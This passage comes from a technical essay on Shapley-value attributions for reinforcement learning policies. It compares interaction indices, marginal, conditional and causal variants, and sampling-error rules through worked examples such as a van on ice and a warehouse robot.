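They add up to −1.85, the same total as before. High speed is better than the van's usual mixture of speeds if nothing is known about the road. On known ice, its effect is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, so it is worse. (The two values of −1.35 are equal only because the van drives fast exactly half of the time.)

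With three or more features, a report that stops at pairs has to put the larger joint effects somewhere. An interaction index is a rule for doing this. The usual axioms have natural extensions to groups of features, but they no longer single out one rule. Three well-known indices result from adding different requirements. Two of them use the interaction of features $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are already known:

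$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens gave an axiomatic basis in 1999, treats the pair as a single player that joins the others in random order. For $n$ features, it is

$$I^{\text{Sh}}_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

Single features keep their Shapley values, which already include the interactions, so adding the interactions counts them twice. For the van, the total becomes 0.175 − 2.025 − 1.35 = −3.2 instead of −1.85. Subtracting half of each pair's interaction from each member's Shapley value corrects the total and gives the separate effects of +0.85 and −1.35.

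With larger joint effects, this subtraction can itself produce wrong signs. In the function $F$ above, each pair has a Shapley interaction of $c/2$, so the three pairs total $3c/2$, although the joint effect is only $c$. The subtraction leaves each feature with a separate effect of $1 - c/6$, which is negative if $c$ is greater than 6, even though every feature and the joint effect raise $F$. Dhamdhere and colleagues make this criticism but give the separate effect as $1 - c/3$, which does not follow from their definition and would not add up to the right total.

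They propose the Shapley-Taylor index instead. For single features and pairs, it is

$$I^{\text{ST}}_{i} = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad I^{\text{ST}}_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

Each feature gets exactly its separate effect, and the dividend of each larger coalition is split equally among the pairs in it. In $F$, every feature gets 1 and every pair gets $c/3$, which adds up to the right total.

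Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the numbers for single features now ignore every coalition except the empty one. Their index chooses the numbers $E_T$ for single features and pairs so that their sums come as close as possible to the worth of every coalition. It minimises

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq F} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le 2} E_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

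and requires an exact match for the empty and the full coalition. The number for the empty set, $E_\emptyset$, is the baseline. With single features only, the same procedure gives the ordinary Shapley values, so Faith-Shap extends them by allowing pairs into the fit. Replacing the limit of 2 with a higher number would also allow triples or larger groups.

For two features, all three indices give the van an interaction of −1.35. With more features, they can disagree even about the sign. Tsai and colleagues give the example of 11 people working on a task that requires at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, but each pair loses 0.1 on average because the two may fail to cooperate. All 11 together achieve 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. From the formulas and the figures of Tsai and colleagues, the indices are:

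| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction, with Shapley values for single people | +0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | +0.95 | −0.091 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 because nobody can achieve anything alone. It must then assign the whole output to the pairs, and each pair's positive value hides the loss from poor cooperation. Faith-Shap matches the task description most closely, giving each person nearly 1 and each pair a loss of nearly 0.1.

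But Shapley-Taylor describes the parliament better than Faith-Shap does. No party can pass a vote without a partner, yet Faith-Shap gives each party ⅓ and each pair 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each party 0 and each pair ⅓. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving every pair 0 in majority votes like this one, and the criticism applies equally to Faith-Shap.

For an agent that sees all its features, I would start with Faith-Shap, because it takes into account the large coalitions closest to the agent's situation. In a small problem, reporting the dividends themselves is safer because it doesn't require choosing an index.

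An interaction index still requires a rule for unknown features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the marginal version of Shapley-Taylor gives zero to a feature the function never uses, but the conditional version may not. The results also depend on the background states. If ice occurred in half of the van's states, the same value function would produce a separate effect of +0.25 for high speed and an interaction of −0.75.

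### The cost of the extra numbers

A report of all single features and pairs contains $n + n(n-1)/2$ numbers. The total grows quickly if it also includes triples:

| Features | Single features only | With pairs | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Taxi) | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 16 (4×4 Minesweeper) | 16 | 136 | 696 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 |

Calculating the interactions exactly requires no new runs of the network, because exact Shapley values already use all $2^n$ coalition values. Sampling requires more computation when interactions are included, because each one combines four coalition values and there are many more quantities to estimate.

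Dhamdhere and colleagues save time by using another attribution method to select the most influential features, then calculating interactions only among those. This can discard the features that matter here. If ice occurs in a third of the van's states, speed has a Shapley value of 0, so a selection based on Shapley values would drop speed, and its interaction with ice would never be calculated.

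The longer report is also harder to read. A Minesweeper square belongs to 15 pairs, and the reader has to combine all 15 interactions with the square's separate effect to see what it does on the present board. One compromise is to show an interaction only if it is larger in size than the separate effect of one of its features and has the opposite sign, because it can then reverse that feature's effect. Several smaller interactions can still reverse a sign together, so the report should also give their sum.

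Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to models of text and house prices. In a film review containing the words "won't be disappointed", the interaction between "won't" and "disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the model's score. Neither word alone would explain the positive rating. In the house price model, the interaction in most of the influential pairs had the opposite sign to the features' separate effects. The researchers attribute this to correlation between the features.

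Recent methods for explaining policies still divide a policy's output among individual features, with no separate values for pairs. Examples are *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* and *ReShap*. Interaction indices could in principle be computed for policies, because they require only the worth of each coalition, which the prediction, behaviour and outcome games all define.

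Taxi would be a good place to start checking for interactions because it has only four features, so four individual effects and six pairwise interactions would be enough for a first check. Beechey and colleagues suspect that the destination gets a small negative attribution for driving south because of coalitions that leave out the passenger's location. If they are right, the destination should have a negative effect on driving south when the passenger's location is unknown, and the interaction between the destination and the passenger's location should be positive.

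### A proposal to drop negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, propose changing the attributions themselves. They presented their work at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and argue that Shapley values undervalue features with negative interactions. They begin by extending the two-feature formula to any number of features:

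$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \neq i}\ \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

A feature's Shapley value is its separate effect plus a weighted sum of its interactions, so every negative interaction lowers it. Chang and colleagues prove that a game has no negative interactions exactly when it is convex, meaning that the value a player adds by joining a coalition never shrinks as the coalition grows. Players in a convex game do best by all working together, so it is reasonable to divide the total they achieve together.

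Neural networks are usually not convex. Many image networks contain steps that output the largest of several inputs, for example, so a second strong input adds little to the first. The efficiency axiom fixes the total, and features with overlapping roles have to share it. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with eight features that are each 0 or 1:

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8)$$

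When all eight features are 1, $x_8$ has a Shapley value of 2.5 and $x_4$ has 3.25, although $x_8$ alone can produce 7 and $x_4$ alone can produce only 4.

Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), replaces every negative $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ in the formula with 0. It gives 7 to $x_8$ and 4 to $x_4$. In a convex game, no $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$ is negative, so API equals the Shapley value.

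Whether 2.5 is too low depends on what the attribution is meant to measure. If someone removes $x_8$ while the other features are present, $f$ falls by only 1, because three other features can still supply 6. Removing $x_4$ lowers it by 3. The Shapley values reflect this difference, while API measures how much a feature could contribute when combined with a favourable set of other features.

Chang and colleagues also write that the Shapley value implicitly assumes non-negative interactions. This claim is too strong, because the axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value for every characteristic function, convex or not. The argument about what players gain by cooperating is weak when applied to features, because they do not choose whether to join a coalition.

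Their claim about zeros is better supported. A Shapley value of 0 can result from positive and negative contributions that cancel, as it does for the van's speed when ice occurs in a third of states. API gives speed a value of +0.5 in that case, so speed at least does not appear irrelevant.

Chang and colleagues tested API on image and text classifiers. In one test, they divided each image into 400 patches and added them in order of attribution until the network's class probabilities almost matched those for the full image. This took 203 patches on average with API and 282 with approximate Shapley values. API therefore seems good at finding the evidence for a class. The test does not check whether negative signs are correct, and none of the experiments involved a reinforcement learning agent.

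API makes the problem worse for the van on ice. The interaction is negative, so API removes it and leaves +0.85 for speed and −1.35 for ice. Speed's attribution is now much larger than its Shapley value of +0.175, even though slowing down would help in this state. In the gridworld with four squares, the colour's attribution for going West doubles from +0.125 to +0.25. API removes only negative terms, so a feature's attribution is never lower than its Shapley value, and its sign can change only towards plus.

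Chang and colleagues warn that removing all negative interactions could misrepresent a feature's influence where a lower output has its own meaning, as in regression, where a model predicts a quantity. The same concern applies to action values, which are also predicted quantities.

Without efficiency, the attributions also no longer add up to the output minus the baseline. For the van, they add up to −0.50 instead of −1.85, and the missing −1.35 is the danger of driving fast on ice. In the example with eight features, the API values add up to 32, while $f$ is 11. Readers therefore can't treat an attribution as a share of the estimate or use the total to check the calculation.

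API also lacks linearity, because it treats positive and negative interactions differently. Subtracting one action's attributions from another's therefore does not give the attributions for the difference between their values. It also matters whether API explains a value or a cost. Suppose ice occurs in half of the van's states, and an engineer defines the cost of driving on as $-Q$. In state (1,1), API gives high speed +0.25 for the value and +0.125 for the cost, so speed appears to raise both, although the cost is the negative of the value. The Shapley values for high speed are −0.125 for the value and +0.125 for the cost.

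## Correlated features and causal readings

In the van example, speed and ice were independent, so marginal and conditional Shapley values agreed. But most agents have correlated features. A robot near its charger usually has a full battery, and a car close to its destination usually drives slowly. With correlated features, the marginal and conditional values for the same feature can have different signs, and the conditional value can be positive or negative even if the network ignores that feature.

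Which sign is right depends on the causal question the reader has in mind.

### Four causal questions

Suppose a warehouse robot has a full battery and a green status light, and the light has a positive attribution for leaving the dock. A reader could take the plus as an answer to any of these questions:

1. What would the network output if someone overwrote the input for the light and left the other inputs alone?
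2. What would the robot do if the light were really red? This depends on how it turned red. Draining the battery changes the light and the battery together, while swapping the bulb changes only the light.
3. Would the robot's return change? It might act differently and earn just as much, or act the same and earn less.
4. Why did training produce a policy that uses the light?

We can answer question 1 with the network alone. For question 2, we need an experiment in the warehouse or a causal model of it, and for question 3 we also need the rest of the episode. Question 4 is about the training process, so we have to compare different training runs to answer it.

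No Shapley value is an exact answer to any of these questions, because it averages over many coalitions. But marginal values are closest to an answer to question 1, and the causal values described below are an attempt to answer question 2.

### A sign for a feature the network ignores

Let $x_1$ be 1 if the battery is full and $x_2$ be 1 if the light is green. The network's value for leaving the dock is $Q = x_1$, which doesn't depend on the light. Each feature is 1 in half of the states the robot visits, and the two have the same value in 90% of those states.

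In state (1,1), the conditional estimate is 0.5 if no feature is known and 1 if the battery is known. If only the light is known, the estimate is 0.9, because the battery is full in 90% of the states with a green light. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\bigr] = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.2$$

In state (1,0), the battery is full but the light is red, perhaps because of a fault. Knowing only that the light is red lowers the estimate to 0.1. The marginal version draws the battery's value independently of the light, so knowing the light's color never changes the estimate.

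| State | Conditional, battery | Conditional, light | Marginal, battery | Marginal, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0 |

$Q$ is 1 in both states, but the light's conditional attribution changes sign between them. If the features agree in a fraction $r$ of states, the attribution is $\tfrac{1}{2}(r - \tfrac{1}{2})$ when the light is green and the negative of that when it is red. The attribution depends only on the colour of the light and on how well the colour predicts the battery.

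The sign of a conditional attribution can also contradict how the network uses a feature. If $Q = x_1 - 0.1x_2$, a green light ($x_2 = 1$) always lowers the value by 0.1. In state (1,1), the light's marginal attribution is −0.05, but its conditional attribution is +0.17 because the green light is still good evidence of a full battery.

Both numbers are correct. The +0.17 means that someone who learns the colour of the light should, on average, raise their estimate of $Q$, but not that a green light makes $Q$ higher.

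### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal values are the right ones for explaining an algorithm. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers plugged into the algorithm. The real battery and the real light are connected, but an engineer can type any pair of numbers into the network. If the engineer sets some inputs, the others keep their usual joint distribution:

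$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_C = x_C)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_C, X_{\bar C})]$$

Here $Y$ is the output, and Judea Pearl's notation $do(X_C = x_C)$ means setting the features in $C$ to these values instead of observing them. The right-hand side is the marginal characteristic function. It requires no knowledge of how batteries affect lights, because the only causal relation it uses is that inputs determine the output.

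Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP attributions with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Contrary to the usual view, Janzing and colleagues think the definition should use marginal averages. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" the SHAP package by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

Their main example is the same as the robot example, except that the two features always agree. The unused feature then has a conditional attribution of +0.25 or −0.25, as large as the used feature's. The nullity axiom does not prevent this because it applies to the game, not to the network. The unused feature changes the worth of some coalitions, so it is not a null player.

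Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone motion data. They defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which for a linear function is the marginal Shapley value. Marginal values came much closer to the correct attributions than conditional ones did. Because the definition favors marginal values, the tests show how far apart the two versions can be but not which is better.

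Sundararajan and Najmi had already shown that conditional values can give credit to irrelevant features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), they also criticise averaging over data more generally. In one example, the function is $X_1 + X_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. If $X_1$ is 2 in 50% of cases and $X_2$ is 2 in 90%, the attributions at (2,2) are 0.5 and 0.1, although the function treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable because the rarer value explains more of the deviation from the average.

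### The case against: states that never occur

Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal values depend on inputs the model will never receive. (The data manifold is the set of inputs that can actually occur.)

In the robot example, this objection is weak, because a full battery with a red light does occur in 5% of states. But suppose the battery and the light always agree. The marginal version still runs the network on (1,0) and (0,1), where nothing in training has corrected its output. If the network happens to output −5 for (1,0), 0 for (0,1) and the correct values elsewhere, the estimates in state (1,1) are:

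| Known features | Marginal estimate | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Battery only | ½(1) + ½(−5) = −2 | 1 |
| Light only | ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal attributions are −1 for the full battery and +1.5 for the green light, while the conditional attributions are +0.25 for both. The battery's negative attribution comes entirely from an output that the robot never uses.

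*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) likewise argues that a model that matches the true function on real data but differs from it elsewhere can have drastically different marginal attributions.

Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately. The paper describes earlier work on models that rely solely on a sensitive feature, such as race. Changing such a model's outputs only for unrealistic inputs can reduce the feature's marginal attribution to zero without changing the model's decisions about real people. Frye and colleagues similarly report a model whose marginal attribution for sex is zero, although it behaves much like the original model on the data.

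Conditional values are safe from this trick because they are the same for any two models that agree on the data. For the same reason, they can't reveal some real differences between models. If the battery and the light always agree in the data, a network that computes $x_1$ and one that computes $x_2$ have identical conditional attributions. The networks will differ if the bulb fails, and only the marginal values show which one will keep working. A state missing from the log may still occur later, so it makes sense to check which mixed states are physically possible before dismissing marginal values.

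### Which version suits an agent

Besides the reason about mean squared error, Beechey and colleagues (2025) choose conditional values for policies because a policy's response to an undefined state cannot be interpreted. They also argue that neural networks tend to use every input a little, so truly irrelevant features are rare and guaranteeing them an attribution of zero has little practical value.

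The second reason is weaker than it looks. In the example with $Q = x_1 - 0.1x_2$, the network does use the light, but the light's conditional attribution has the opposite sign to its effect on $Q$. The disagreement is about how much credit correlated features receive, and it is just clearest when a feature has exactly zero effect.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call this the "indirect influence" debate in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) and find serious problems on both sides. Conditional values require an extra model of how the features are related, and marginal values require running the network on inputs outside its training distribution.

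They also ask whether an unused feature is an input at all, since a function without it would give the same outputs. Conditional values depend on whether such features are counted as inputs. If an engineer deletes the unused light from the robot's network, the battery's attribution in state (1,1) rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although every output is unchanged. If the engineer instead adds unused inputs that are exact copies of the battery reading, the battery and its copies receive equal attributions. With nine copies and no light, the battery's attribution is 0.05.

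*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts the output in the observed data, since the versions answer different questions. It also mentions a compromise that changes the inputs as the marginal version does, but uses only combinations that can occur. Like Sundararajan and Najmi, it recommends that papers state which version they use. This matters because many papers call marginal values "interventional", which readers could easily take to mean an intervention in the world.

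When reading the sign of a single feature, it helps to compute both the conditional and the marginal attribution. If they agree, the choice between them matters little. If the conditional attribution has a clear sign but the marginal one is near zero, the sign probably comes from a correlation with another feature.

### Causal Shapley values

Marginal values ignore the fact that changing one feature of the world may change others. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include these changes by applying the intervention to the real features:

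$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}[f(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)]$$

This looks like the formula of Janzing and colleagues, but here the unknown features respond to the intervention as they would in the world. For example, charging the battery turns the light green, but painting the light green does not change the battery's charge.

The light is only one possible meaning of $x_2$. Suppose instead that it records whether the robot spent the night on its charger, which causes the battery to be full. Or suppose it records whether cleaners mopped the floor overnight, and both mopping and charging happen when the warehouse is closed. The numbers in the log could be the same in all three cases, with 90% agreement and $Q = x_1$. The attributions of $x_2$ in state (1,1) would be:

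| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ (night on the charger) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ (status light) | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both share a cause (mopped floor) | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

In the first row, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the chance of a full battery from 0.5 to 0.9, so the calculation is the same as for conditional values. In the other two rows, setting $x_2$ does not affect the battery, so the estimate stays at 0.5 and the attribution to $x_2$ is zero. In state (1,0), every nonzero number in the table becomes negative.

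The log alone cannot tell us which row applies. Someone has to know how the warehouse works.

Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct effect, which reaches the output through the feature's own input, and an indirect effect, which passes through other features. The +0.2 for a night on the charger is entirely indirect. Reporting the two parts separately would keep readers from concluding that the network uses the charging record. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so they are zero for a root cause that acts only through other features.

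A full causal model is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues use a simpler description:

1. Sort the features into groups, with causes in earlier groups than their effects.
2. For each group, state whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other.
3. Estimate the joint distribution of the features from data. Heskes and colleagues assume a multivariate normal distribution.
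4. For each coalition, fix the known features and draw the unknown ones group by group, so that they respond to earlier groups. Within a group, they respond to the fixed features only if the features affect each other.
5. Run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs.

When all features are in one group, the result is the marginal version of the attribution if they share a hidden common cause, and the conditional version if they affect each other.

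Heskes and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values explain both days in almost the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values reflect this difference by also crediting the season, which affects the temperature.

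The main argument for these values is that they match how people assign causes. Heskes and colleagues did not test this with users and say that user studies are still needed.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed a different way to include causal knowledge. Their version averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects, rather than over all orders. In its original form, it keeps the conditional characteristic function.

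If a night on the charger causes a full battery, the charging record is always added first. It raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, and the battery level then raises it to 1.0. The charging record gets +0.4 and the battery level gets +0.1, so most of the credit goes to the root cause. The attributions still add up to the output minus the baseline, but symmetry no longer holds.

According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the method works even when we know little about the causal structure. If we know only that one feature is an ancestor of the others, we can put it first and average over all orders of the rest.

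The table shows a drawback of the asymmetric version. When two features share a cause, neither has to come first, so this version averages over both orders and gives the mopped floor +0.2. Heskes and colleagues point out that conditioning on observation cannot distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. Using their causal characteristic function with restricted orders fixes this and gives the mopped floor 0.

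Asymmetric values can also change sharply because of a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues use a function that is 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the function is 1, each feature has an attribution of +¼. Now suppose someone declares that the first feature comes before the second, although the first has no influence on the second. Knowing only the first feature never changes the estimate, so its attribution drops to 0 and the second feature's rises to +½, even though the data, the function and the strength of the causal link haven't changed.

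Heskes and colleagues suggest using asymmetric orders only where there is a clear order in time, and ordinary averaging where the causal model may be wrong.

### The policy creates correlations

An agent's actions help create the correlations in its data, whereas the correlations in a table of house prices or medical records exist before anyone trains a model.

Suppose $x_2$ records whether the robot is in the loading bay, and $Q$ is still equal to $x_1$. One policy sends the robot to load only after charging, so a full battery and the loading bay go together in 90% of states. Another policy loads first and then charges elsewhere, so they go together in only 10%. If an engineer explains the same network using each policy's states, being in the loading bay gets a conditional attribution of +0.2 with the first policy's states and −0.2 with the second's. Its marginal attribution is 0 in both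 cases.

The road signs from earlier are a similar case, because the arrow's direction correlates with distance only because of the route the policy takes. If the vehicle took the other, equally long route and the second sign on that route also pointed right, the arrow would be the same at both junctions. At the first junction, the direction's attribution for the predicted return would then change from −0.25 to 0 and the distance's from −0.25 to −0.5, although the junction's value would still be 8.

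Conditional values reflect both the network and the policy's usual behavior, so they are less useful to an engineer who wants to know only what the network computes.

The features of a state all describe the same moment, and most causes take time to act. If two features are correlated because earlier states and actions affected both, their causal Shapley values equal their marginal ones, unless a physical or geometric relation links the features at the same instant.

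It is tempting to draw an arrow anyway whenever one feature affects another later on. But an action value already includes later consequences, so the arrow can count an effect twice. Suppose the robot earns a point in each of two steps if its battery is full during that step. The battery is full in the second step exactly when the robot is plugged in during the first. With $x_1$ for a full battery now and $x_2$ for being plugged in now, the value is

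$$V = x_1 + x_2$$

The second term is the later benefit of being plugged in. If the features again agree in 90% of states, the marginal attribution of being plugged in is +0.5 in state (1,1). Adding a causal arrow from $x_2$ to $x_1$ raises this to +0.7. The extra 0.2 credits being plugged in for the present charge, which came from plugging in earlier.

### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares the two versions on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy has eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever's base, the lever's angle and the target angle. It outputs a movement for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper.

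They trained the policy in two simulators and then ran it for 15 episodes on the real arm. They picked three moments from these episodes to explain, in which the arm pushes, grasps or pulls the lever, and used the remaining episodes as background states.

The causal version orders the features as target angle, joint angles, the gripper's opening and distances, and finally the lever's angle. The arrow from the joints to the distances is sound because the gripper's position follows from the joint angles by geometry.

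The causal and marginal values differed mostly in how they divided credit between features that carry similar information. Causal values generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while marginal values gave more to the distances. In the pulling event, the two distances made up over half of the total size of the marginal attributions for three of the four outputs.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal values can agree better with human intuition, since the policy controls the joints and needs to know where they are. However, the lever's angle had the smallest causal attributions overall at the moment of grasping. They call this curious, because the lever's position should matter a great deal for grasping it. They suggest that features earlier in the order probably received some of the attribution that should have gone to the angle.

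A negative gripper command means "close". While the arm was pushing with the gripper closed, all but one feature had negative attributions in both versions. Remman and colleagues take this to mean that most of the situation led the agent to keep the gripper closed. More precisely, these features lower the command from its average over the background states.

They also report two faults in their causal order. The software required them to include the target angle, although they considered it causally unconnected to the other features. They put it first, expecting the method to find almost no indirect effect, and its attributions were indeed about the same in both versions. The software also made them include a causal link from the joints to the gripper's opening that may not exist.

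The target affects later joint and lever angles through the agent's actions, even though the mechanics of the arm don't connect it to the other features. The policy takes the target as an input and moves the lever towards it. A causal diagram of a working agent has to include such paths or state that it leaves them out.

The study shows that the choice of version can shift credit considerably on real hardware. It can't establish which version is correct, because it compares them at only three moments of one policy and judges them by the researchers' intuition. Later work on Shapley values for agents, by Beechey and colleagues and in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, uses conditional values instead, which require no causal order but do not separate causes from correlations.

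### Causal confusion

The fourth question, why training made a policy use a feature, matters most when the policy uses the wrong one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Its well-known example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a policy can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when someone is in the road. That policy matches the recordings closely but fails when it has to drive, so the extra information from the light makes it worse.

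The robot's numbers can show what attributions would reveal here. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a pedestrian is ahead and $x_2$ be 1 if the light is on, with 90% agreement in the recordings as before. A sound policy brakes exactly when $x_1$ is 1, and a confused one brakes exactly when $x_2$ is 1. When a pedestrian has just appeared and the light is still off, the attributions for braking are:

| Policy | Conditional, pedestrian | Conditional, light | Marginal, pedestrian | Marginal, light |
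|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (brakes) | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Confused (does not brake) | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |

The confused policy's conditional attribution of +0.2 for the pedestrian is dangerously reassuring, because this policy ignores pedestrians. The marginal version correctly gives 0.

The choice of background states also matters. If the light is off at the start and the confused policy drives by itself, the policy never brakes, so the light never comes on. With these states as background, the probability of braking in the conditional version is 0 for every coalition, so every attribution is also 0.

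Even the marginal values show only that the policy uses the light. To find out why, someone could retrain it with the light hidden, or on recordings in which the light is sometimes broken, and compare the results. For a similar purpose, de Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with different assumptions about which features cause the expert's actions. They then chose between the assumptions through interventions, either asking the expert or letting the policy act.

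A reinforcement learning agent is partly protected from this mistake because it acts during training and loses reward when it fails to brake. But this only helps with correlations that sometimes fail during training. If the warehouse robot never encounters a faulty light in training, a policy that reads the light earns the same reward as one that reads the battery.

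## When estimation error changes the sign

The worked examples so far use exact attributions, which can rarely be calculated for a real agent. Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, and each coalition requires an average over states. Rachum and colleagues put the limit for exact SVERL values at about 20 features. The largest Mastermind game in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* has at least 280 billion states and 36 features, which form about 69 billion coalitions.

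In practice, people estimate attributions from samples, so an attribution close to zero can get the wrong sign by chance. A faulty characteristic function can also produce a wrong sign, no matter how large the sample is.

### Sampling feature orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders in which features can become known, so the simplest estimate is an average over a few random orders:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
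2. Make the features known one at a time, and record how much each one changes the estimate.
3. Repeat this for $m$ orders and average the changes for each feature.

Beechey and colleagues outlined a method of this kind for agents in 2025 but did not test it. There are many variants, which *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes as generally unbiased, meaning right on average, but with different amounts of random error.

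The standard error measures the typical size of the random error. If a feature's recorded changes have standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

For the van driving fast on ice, speed changes the estimate by +0.85 if it comes before ice and by −0.50 if it comes after. The average is +0.175, and both changes are 0.675 away from it, so the standard error is $0.675/\sqrt{m}$. One order gives speed the wrong sign half of the time, and an average over ten orders still does so 17% of the time. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so an interval around +0.175 excludes zero only if

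$$m > \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.675}{0.175}\right)^2 \approx 57.2$$

which means 58 orders. Even then, about half of all runs give an estimate below +0.175, and their intervals still include zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero takes about 117 orders. Ice is much easier, because both of its changes are negative and a single order gives the right sign.

These numbers assume exact coalition values. With the marginal version, people usually estimate the values from a small set of background states and reuse that set for every order. With ten random states, speed's attribution is negative about 5% of the time, even if we average over every order. Drawing a new background state for each order avoids this, because the recorded changes then vary with both the order and the background state, and the standard error covers both. For the van, the standard deviation rises to 1.07 and the number of orders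 needed rises from 58 to 144, but each order takes less computation because it needs no averages over states.

### When a sign is settled

A reasonable rule is to choose the number of orders in advance and call a sign settled if the attribution is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and undetermined otherwise.

The threshold should be higher if the report covers many features. If 16 features all have true attributions of zero and their errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes the test. Dividing the 5% error rate by 16 raises the threshold to about 3 standard errors.

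*Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) estimates the error during sampling, so the user can stop once the error is small enough. Stopping as soon as an interval excludes zero is riskier, because every check is another chance to draw the wrong conclusion.

The rule also relies on a normal approximation. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that this approximation is exact only for infinitely many samples, and that its error for a finite number is usually unknown. The error can be serious if a feature has a rare but large effect. Take 20 features that are all 1, with a reference state of all zeros, and the function

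$$F = x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_{20} - 40\,x_1x_2\cdots x_{20}$$

Each of the 20 features adds 1 to $F$ unless it comes last, in which case it lowers $F$ by 39. Its Shapley value is therefore −1. In ten sampled orders, at least ten of the features never come last. All their recorded changes are +1, so their estimated Shapley values are +1 with a standard error of zero, even though the true values are negative.

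The 20 estimates still add up to the correct total of −20, because the changes within each order always do. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the signs are right.

Maleki and colleagues give sample sizes that hold without the normal approximation. If a feature's changes lie within a range of width $r$, the error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$m \geq \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

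This formula requires 110 orders for the van's speed and 2,952 for the 20-feature example to get the sign right with 95% probability. It can only be used if the range is known.

### The regression in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, a popular estimator from the SHAP package, samples coalitions instead of orders. It fits one number per feature with the weighted regression from Faith-Shap. This regression gives the Shapley values if it includes every coalition.

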